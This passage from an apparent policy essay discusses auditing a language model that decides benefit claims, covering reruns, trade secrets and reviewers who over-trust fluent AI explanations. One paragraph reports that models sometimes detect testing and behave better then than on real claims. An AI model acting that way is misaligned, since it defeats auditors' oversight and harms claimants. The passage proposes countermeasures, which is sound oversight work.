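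The agency's contract must require the company to keep old versions of the model available for these tests. Companies can protect most trade secrets during the tests, because the auditor needs the model's answers, not its code. Development records are more sensitive. Deeks suggests that a judge could inspect them privately, or an independent expert could do so under a confidentiality agreement. Caputo would have the agency state in its record what the company withheld and why, so that a court could decide whether the secrecy was justified. Idaho's trade secrecy claim hid a badly flawed budget formula for a time, which is a good reason to give courts that power.

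Applicants might use reruns to find out which lies work. Stewart would allow reruns only after a refusal and limit each person to 50. He points out that people in the United States have tested landlords for discrimination since 1968 despite similar worries. The risk is lower for facts the agency can verify, such as whether a job involves bending, which an employer can confirm. Nobody can confirm how much an applicant's back hurts, so for facts like pain the agency could let an auditor or a licensed representative run the test.

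Stewart's limit of 50 runs would be too low for a language model whose answers vary between runs. If it takes 20 runs of each version to distinguish a real effect from chance, testing one changed fact uses 40 of them. It would be better to limit the number of facts a person can change than the number of runs.

An organization could cheat too, by making its model behave better in the testing system than on real claims, as some carmakers did with emissions tests. This can also happen without anyone intending it, because models sometimes detect that they are being tested, according to research that Kolt and colleagues cite. The auditor should therefore mix test claims into the ordinary queue and compare the results with those from the testing system.

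### Reviewers who trust fluent reasons

A persuasive letter may lead a reviewer to approve a bad decision, because convincing reasons are easy to produce. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers secretly switched the outcome of people's choices, and people then gave convincing reasons for choices they had not made.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of reviews or answer law school admission questions with an AI system's help. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the system's answer, whether or not it was right. This is a serious problem for any duty that relies on a person reading the model's reasons, especially as Engel and colleagues found that better reasoning was only a weak sign of a correct outcome.

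But reviewers do not always defer. *Street-Level AI* cites research on child welfare workers who rejected recommendations they thought wrong for the case, despite pressure from their organization to conform. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the system made them think first, for example by asking for their answer before showing its own. Participants liked these versions less, so an agency that chooses a system by staff preference may end up with one that leaves staff more reliant on wrong advice.

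At the benefits agency, an examiner who hears an appeal should record her own decision before she sees the model's letter. The auditor can also test whether reviewers are paying attention by mixing 100 refusals known to be wrong into their ordinary work. If the reviewers overturn only 20, the agency should not count their approval as a safeguard.
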